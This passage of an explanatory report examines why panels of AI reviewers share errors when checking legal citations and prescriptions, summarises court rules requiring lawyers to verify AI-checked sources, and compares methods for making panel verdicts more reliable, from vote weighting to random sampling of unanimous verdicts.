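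The Colombian results suggest that models recall such details especially poorly. Manrique and colleagues had AI judges score the models' short written answers from 0 to 1 by comparing them with experts' answers. Scores were lowest on questions about which judge had decided a case (0.24) and whether a legal rule existed (0.28).

Even when a cited authority is real, it may not support the argument. The brief in *Noland* cited *Peake v. Underwood* as holding that a second motion to end a case early, without new facts or law, is frivolous and subject to sanctions. *Peake* does concern sanctions, but for a frivolous pleading, and it doesn't discuss second motions. A reviewer who looked up the case would find that it exists, and after a quick skim might think it supports the brief's claim.

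This second kind of error was much more common in the Colombian test. Manrique and colleagues examined 5,140 citations to numbered legal rules in the models' written answers. They found that 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real rule that did not support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a rule that did not exist. Checking only whether each cited rule existed would therefore have caught about one bad citation in 29. The proportion may be quite different for case law.

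GPT-5.4 classified these citations, and a legal team checked a sample of its work. The model and the team agreed on whether an answer contained a bad citation in 91% of cases. In the other 9%, the model missed a bad citation that the team found. It raised no false alarms, so its objections were more reliable than its approvals. If half of the answers contained a bad citation, for example, the model would have missed 18% of those answers. It also had an expert's reference answer, which a lawyer checking a new brief would not have.

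GPT-5.4 was also one of the 15 models tested, and had the highest share of correct citations, at 90.3%. Manrique and colleagues found that it marked its own answers more harshly than people did, so it didn't seem to favour itself. But that comparison used overall quality marks, so it doesn't rule out that GPT-5.4 missed some of its own citation errors because it misunderstood the law in the same way when answering and when marking.

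Different models could also misread a case in the same way, for instance if they had all learned about it from the same inaccurate summary. The 87% match between wrong answers suggests that models share mistaken beliefs about Colombian law. The test didn't supply the judgments, so it doesn't show how often models would misread a judgment they were given.

Web search doesn't remove this risk. In a later filing, Feldman quoted a sentence as if it came from the *Mata* decision, but Failla found that it came from an online article about the decision. A checker that searched for the sentence would find it on a page about the right case and might approve it. Commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents also make mistakes. They answered 17% to 33% of questions incorrectly in an earlier study by Magesh and others, which Manrique and colleagues cite.

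### Contracts, document review and simulated judging

The Colombian benchmark and the court cases are weak evidence of how panels perform at other legal tasks. In contract review, the models are given the text, so they depend less on memory. They could still all overlook one changed word in a standard clause. Researchers could measure this by planting such changes in real contracts and counting the ones that no reviewer catches.

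In document review for a lawsuit, a majority vote has the same drawback as in the review of scientific papers. It would discard a relevant document that only one reviewer recognised. Sending a lawyer every document that any reviewer flags would keep that document, but would also give the lawyer more irrelevant ones to read, so the choice depends on which mistake is worse.

Simulated judging is harder to test because many disputes have no agreed right answer. If several models decide a case the same way, they may have applied the law correctly, or they may share a preference that a human judge would reject. Comparing their decisions with the actual judgment would measure how well they predict courts, which is not quite the same as measuring whether they are right.

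### What lawyers must verify themselves

Courts generally allow lawyers to use AI, but lawyers must still read the sources they cite, even when several AI systems have approved them. The California Court of Appeal said that no court filing should contain a citation that the responsible attorney has not "personally read and verified", whether it came from AI or anywhere else. In federal court, Failla relied on *Park v. Kim*, an earlier appeal decision that requires lawyers to at least read the authorities they cite and so confirm that they exist and are valid. She held that Feldman would have broken this rule even if his whole account of the AI checks had been true.

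The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GPN-AI)*, a practice note from April 2026, requires the person responsible for a document to confirm both that the cited authorities exist and that they support the argument. This also applies to people without a lawyer. The note warns that AI may confirm that information is accurate when it isn't.

In New South Wales (NSW), the Land and Environment Court's *Practice Note Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* requires authors to verify that their citations exist, are accurate and are relevant, and forbids them to use generative AI for this. In January 2025, the Supreme Court of NSW (2025) added the word "solely" to the corresponding paragraph of its own note, so lawyers there may use AI as an extra check but not as the only one. The District Court of NSW's *Generative AI Practice Note and Judicial Guidelines*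 (2024) and the Local Court of NSW's *Practice Note* adopt the Supreme Court's version.

Professional bodies pass these rulings on to their members. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* criticises Feldman for continuing to use flawed research methods and failing to check his citations. The New Zealand Law Society's *Case Law AI* lists a ruling that lawyers cannot leave it to a client to verify authorities. It also lists a 2026 decision in which a British tribunal confirmed that existing guidance on AI research covers solicitors and regulated immigration advisers.

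## Ways to make a panel's verdict more reliable

One remedy is to bring in evidence that the AI reviewers may never have had, for example by having a lawyer read a cited judgment. Most other remedies work with the reviewers' own verdicts, changing which models are on the panel, how many must approve, how much each vote counts, or how the models debate. Each has raised accuracy in some tests, but they all depend on the reviewers differing, so they mostly miss errors that every reviewer makes.

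### Choosing members

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that choosing the most accurate models produces the best panel if their errors are independent. If errors are correlated, a weaker model that fails on different questions may improve the panel more than a stronger one.

One method builds the panel one model at a time. At each step it picks the candidate with the largest conditional mutual information, I(Y; Xⱼ | X_S), where Y is the right answer, Xⱼ is the candidate's answer and X_S is the set of answers from the models already chosen. This measures how much the candidate's answer reduces the remaining uncertainty about the right one. A near copy of a model already on the panel adds almost no information, however accurate it is, and the same is true of a model that guesses.

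Turkmen and colleagues compared ways to choose a panel from 12 models, using medical exam questions turned into true-or-false statements. A panel of the five most accurate models, four of them from OpenAI, was wrong 17.0% of the time. A panel of five chosen by mutual information was wrong 16.3% of the time. In one run, it consisted of two OpenAI models, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best single model in that run was wrong about 16.9% of the time, so the panel of the most accurate models did no better than its best member, while the one chosen by mutual information did slightly better. Choosing models mainly for their differences was worse than either method, with an error rate of about 17.3%, because it brought in models that were right only two-thirds of the time.

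Adding one model at a time can also miss a good combination. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) constructs a case in which two adviser models add nothing individually, but together they let the model that combines their answers be right every time. Adding one model at a time skips both and selects two other advisers that are each right 80% of the time.

No selection method removes the errors that all the candidates share. Turkmen and colleagues calculated how often an unlimited panel would still be wrong if every model had accuracy a and every pair had the same latent correlation ρ:

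Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √ρ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Latent correlation is the correlation between models' hidden, normally distributed scores, where a model errs if its score falls below a cut-off. It is higher than φ. For two models that are each right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.55, the average on the medical questions, corresponds to a φ of about 0.33. A panel with an unlimited number of such models would still be wrong 12.8% of the time.

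The method also needs questions with known answers, and Turkmen and colleagues used 80% of theirs to choose the models and learn how to combine them. A user without such questions might choose models from different developers, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. In Turkmen and colleagues' test, latent correlations were 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, found the reverse when models judged faulty items, with averages of 0.48 within families and 0.60 between them. After they allowed for ability and type of task, the difference could have been due to chance. Kim and colleagues and Kohli also found that the developer had only a small effect. Choosing different developers is a reasonable first guess, but counting how often models are wrong together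 on the user's own kind of item, like the audit that Amoei and colleagues propose for hospitals, is a much better guide.

### Choosing how many must approve

A panel that needs only one approval rarely blocks a correct item, but it passes a wrong one whenever any reviewer misses the error. Requiring every reviewer to approve lets few wrong items through, but one mistaken objection is then enough to block a correct item.

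Suppose three reviewers check 1,000 prescriptions, 100 of them with a wrong dose. Each reviewer approves 10% of the wrong doses and rejects 10% of the correct ones. The table shows the expected results for independent errors and for errors with φ = 0.4 under the Beta distribution used earlier.

| Approvals required | Wrong doses approved, independent | Correct doses rejected, independent | Wrong doses approved, φ = 0.4 | Correct doses rejected, φ = 0.4 |
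|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 27.1 | 0.9 | 19.0 | 25.4 |
| Two | 2.8 | 25.2 | 8.1 | 73.3 |
| Three | 0.1 | 243.9 | 2.8 | 171.2 |

If errors are independent, requiring three approvals instead of two stops 2.7 more wrong doses but causes 219 more false alarms. This is worthwhile only if a missed wrong dose is at least 81 times as bad as a false alarm. With correlated errors, the stricter rule stops 5.3 more wrong doses and causes 98 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a missed wrong dose is about 18 times as bad. A hospital that considered a missed wrong dose 50 times as bad and assumed independence would choose a majority vote, although requiring all three approvals would be better. Even then, all three reviewers would approve about three wrong doses.

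Li and Hai measured how much the choice of threshold matters. They collected 174,384 votes from 20 open-weight models (whose parameters can be downloaded) and 8 commercial ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to math problems, computer programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Li and Hai used half of the items to measure error rates and correlations, chose thresholds based on those measurements, and tested the thresholds on the other half.

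The loss was the share of good items rejected plus the share of bad items accepted, with the second share multiplied by a factor between 0.25 and 4 to reflect how common and how harmful such errors are. The average loss, multiplied by 100, was 60.25 for a majority vote, 52.50 with the threshold that would be best if errors were independent, and 50.77 with one that allowed for the measured correlations. About four-fifths of the improvement came from taking this factor and individual error rates into account. Allowing for correlation changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but reduced the average loss by only a further 1.73.

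Asking the same model again barely improved the verdict. The median latent correlation between repeated votes from one model was 1.00, and taking the majority of three such votes reduced the loss by only 0.001 on average (before multiplying by 100). The models gave one-word verdicts, which probably made them repeat themselves more. When five of them reasoned before judging factual claims, the correlation between repeated votes fell to about 0.80, still far above the 0.38 between different models that also reasoned first.

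Adding different models helped more, but not always. Going from 3 models to 25 reduced the loss on factual claims from 0.245 to 0.194. On mathematics, the loss rose from 0.895 to 0.921, probably because many of the small models scored close to chance.

Li and Hai's model also reproduces the effect that Gunn and colleagues described with the identity parade. If reviewers err together more often on bad items than on good ones, nine approvals out of nine can be weaker evidence that an item is good than eight out of nine. An approval threshold cannot account for this, because any threshold that accepts eight approvals also accepts nine.

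### Weighting the votes

Counting every vote equally wastes information when some reviewers are better than others. The Dawid–Skene method, which Kohli tried on his nine judges, tries to correct for this in four steps:

1. Give each item a provisional answer, usually the majority's.
2. Compare each reviewer's votes with the provisional answers, and estimate how often it approves good items and how often it approves bad ones.
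3. Use these rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability that each item is good. Reviewers that seem reliable now count for more.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

The third step assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose reviewers A and B always give the same verdict and are right 80% of the time, while C errs independently and is right 90% of the time. The majority verdict is then always that of A and B. Measured against it, A and B look perfect and C looks right only 74% of the time, so the method gives C less weight and is right 80% of the time, less often than C alone.

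*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared Dawid–Skene with a majority vote on six datasets. Dawid–Skene did better on three and worse on the other three, including one where its accuracy was 55.1%, compared with 70.1% for the majority vote.

Their own method, CARE, tries to separate an item's quality from other influences that push several judges in the same direction, such as a tendency to score long answers highly. With numerical scores, it works as follows:

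1. Calculate how each pair of judges' scores vary together after allowing for all the other judges. These figures come from the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix.
2. Split that matrix into two parts, S − L. S holds direct links between particular pairs of judges, and L holds a few hidden factors that affect many judges at once.
3. Decide which hidden factor is quality. By default, CARE picks the strongest.
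4. Estimate each item's quality from its scores, giving more weight to the judges that follow the quality factor most closely.

A second version, for categories and preferences, sorts the judges into three roughly independent groups. It uses the way the groups' scores vary together to estimate what scores good and bad items receive with and without the hidden influence, then calculates the probability that each item is good.

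Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with 11 to 20 small judges on 12 sets of items. On all six sets with numerical scores, it came closer to the human ratings than any other method tested. Its largest improvement over a majority vote reduced the error by 26.8%, from 0.851 to 0.623, but simply averaging the scores reduced it to 0.686. One of CARE's two versions was the most accurate method on five of the other six sets, but it was not always obvious which version to use. On one set of preferences, the two versions scored 69.5% and 54.3%, and a majority vote scored 62.6%.

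CARE was also less affected by superficial additions to an answer. When Zhao and colleagues tested answers altered to include a fake citation, CARE's scores moved by 0.23 points on average on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.33 for a simple average.

Neither method can recover the right answer when every reviewer makes the same mistake. If all three models approve a tenfold dose, their votes are identical to the votes for a correct dose, so a method that uses only the votes can't distinguish the two. CARE can correct a shared bias that leaves its own pattern across many items. But if the judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, length is the strongest factor, and the third step will label it quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of items rated by people as a fallback, which could reveal this error. In Kohli's tests, where the judges' errors overlapped heavily,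 weighting never closed more than about a fifth of the gap between the real panel and an independent one.

### Changing the debate

Estornell and Liu changed what the models read between rounds in three ways. Diversity pruning passes on only the answers that differ most from each other, so that ten repetitions of one answer no longer outweigh a single alternative. Quality pruning keeps the answers closest in meaning to the question. In misconception refutation, a model lists the errors it finds in each answer and then corrects them.

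In debates among six models over ten rounds, the three changes together usually helped. Compared with ordinary debate, they raised accuracy on MMLU from 74% to 79% for copies of GPT-3.5, and on arithmetic from 33% to 48% for copies of Llama-3. Some groups gained nothing, and some of the changes lowered accuracy when used alone. Pruning can protect a minority answer only if at least one model has already given it. Refutation could in principle correct a unanimous mistake, unless the model looking for errors has the same misconception.

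A panel can also keep the debate as it is and change how it counts the votes. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each answered 1,754 questions alone and then debated for two rounds. They still split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of those, about a quarter. Always siding with the minority would therefore have given the wrong answer on the other 511.

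He and colleagues trained a classifier, built from decision trees, to recognise when the majority in a debate is wrong. It used 22 features of the debate, such as whether the minority kept its position, whether it offered new arguments, and how often the others endorsed its reasoning. The classifier overturned 48 majority verdicts, 39 of them correctly, which raised accuracy by 1.71 percentage points. All 11 of its reversals on grade-school mathematics were correct. When GPT-4o was asked to read the same debates and decide, it made 70 correct reversals and 94 incorrect ones, which lowered accuracy by 1.37 percentage points.

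The classifier's reported gain may be somewhat too high, because He and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each test using the same questions they evaluated it on. With a single cut-off for all six tests, also chosen on those questions, the gain was 1.08 points. Even a perfect classifier would have left 15.7% of the questions wrong, because neither the majority nor the minority answered them correctly. These include every question on which all three models gave the same wrong answer.

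Debaters may also do better when they collaborate instead of competing. In *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models look for errors in other models' responses. One model in each pair also acted as judge. In the competitive version, the debaters defended opposite verdicts. Some misread the task or made overconfident claims to support their side, and the judge then missed many errors. In the collaborative version, the debaters filled in what the other had overlooked, looked for a flaw in their own claims and stated their confidence. A program checked that their quotations matched the source word for word.

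The main score, F2, combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct, giving more weight to the share of errors found. When looking for errors in GPT-4's responses, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.2 alone. With Llama-3.1-70B as a partner, it scored 86.3 in collaborative debate and 57.3 in competitive debate. Two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, scored 71.4 and 74.1 alone and 81.3 together.

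A reviewer can get a high F2 score by flagging freely. If half of all responses contain an error, a reviewer that flags every response scores 83.3. By F1, which weights precision and recall equally, GPT-4o-mini gained only 1.4 points from collaboration, though the two reasoning models together still scored 4.6 points higher than the better one alone. The quotation check stops a debater from inventing evidence, but a genuine quotation may not support the claim.

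Rules for stopping a debate early mainly save computation. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, ran debates among seven copies of one model for up to ten rounds. After each round, they estimated how the number of correct judges varied across items, and they stopped when this distribution had barely changed for two rounds in a row. Debates ended after two to eight rounds and were at most about one percentage point less accurate than debates that ran all ten. Debate beat a majority vote in 15 of 22 comparisons. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash on one test, but fell from 81.8% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B on another.

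The seven judges tended to end up either all correct or all wrong, and the distribution is equally stable in both cases. The rule can therefore detect that the judges' opinions have settled, but not whether they are correct. It also requires an answer key because it counts correct verdicts. A user without one could count matching verdicts instead, but would then usually be waiting for dissent to disappear.

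### Adding outside evidence

The simplest safeguard is to record each reviewer's answer before it sees the others. In Shu's experiment, a checking vote could change some verdicts before the debate but none after it. Recording answers first preserves any initial disagreement, but it doesn't correct an error that every reviewer starts with.

Giving reviewers different source documents can keep them from all making such an error if the cause is a faulty document. In the earlier example where half the prescriptions were wrong, a fault in the software that extracts the dose made every reviewer approve in 2% of cases. With three reviewers, 2.8% of unanimous approvals were then wrong. If one of the three reads the original prescription instead, which the fault doesn't affect, the figure falls to 0.4%. Using different documents doesn't help if the error comes from a source they share, such as an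 outdated handbook from which two websites copied their dosing tables.

Tests, calculators and databases can catch errors that every model on a panel makes, because they don't depend on what the models have learned. For example, running a test shows whether a program passes it, and searching a court's database shows whether a judgment is listed there. When Wang and colleagues challenged unanimous medical answers, retrieved documents changed some of the wrong answers, but an instruction to doubt the answers changed none of the wrong ones.

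A failed check should normally stop the item until someone explains the failure, rather than count as one vote that a unanimous panel can override. A passed check is weaker evidence, because the tests may not cover the faulty case, or a cited judgment may exist but not support the argument.

### Checking a sample of unanimous cases

Many systems send a person only the items on which reviewers disagree. Suppose three reviewers give 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts, each is wrong 10% of the time, and φ is again 0.4 under the Beta distribution. They split on about 162 items and agree on 838. A person who settles every split correctly fixes the 53 items on which the majority was wrong, which cuts the panel's error rate from 8.1% to 2.8%. The remaining errors are the 28 items on which all three were wrong, which the person never sees. If the panel debates until it agrees, the person receives no items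 to check.

The only way to find out how common unanimous errors are is to check some unanimous verdicts, as Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend for clinical AI. The cases have to be a random sample, because a person who picks the suspicious ones will miss errors that look ordinary. If a share r of unanimous verdicts is wrong, the probability that a sample of n contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

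For r = 5%, a sample needs at least 59 cases to give a 95% chance of finding an error. Rarer errors require larger samples.

| Share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong | Cases needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

These numbers hold only if the person recognises every error. Someone who notices only four in five would need 74 cases to detect a 5% error rate. The person should also judge each case before seeing the panel's verdict. When Agarwaal and colleagues showed reviewers an AI judge's findings, the reviewers judged more than twice as many scenes to be wrong. Seeing the panel's approval could just as easily lead a person to overlook an error.

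If 59 randomly chosen unanimous verdicts are checked and none is wrong, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all unanimous verdicts are wrong. Among 10,000 such verdicts, there could still be almost 500 errors. Measuring an error rate of about 5% to within two percentage points takes roughly 460 cases. The result is an average over all kinds of cases, so a hospital that wants the same assurance about children's prescriptions needs a separate sample of those.

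Sampling corrects few errors directly. In the example above, a sample of 59 would contain about two of the 28 unanimous mistakes. Sampling is mainly useful for tracing mistakes to a cause. If one happened because the extraction software dropped a decimal point, the hospital can search all its past approvals for the same fault.
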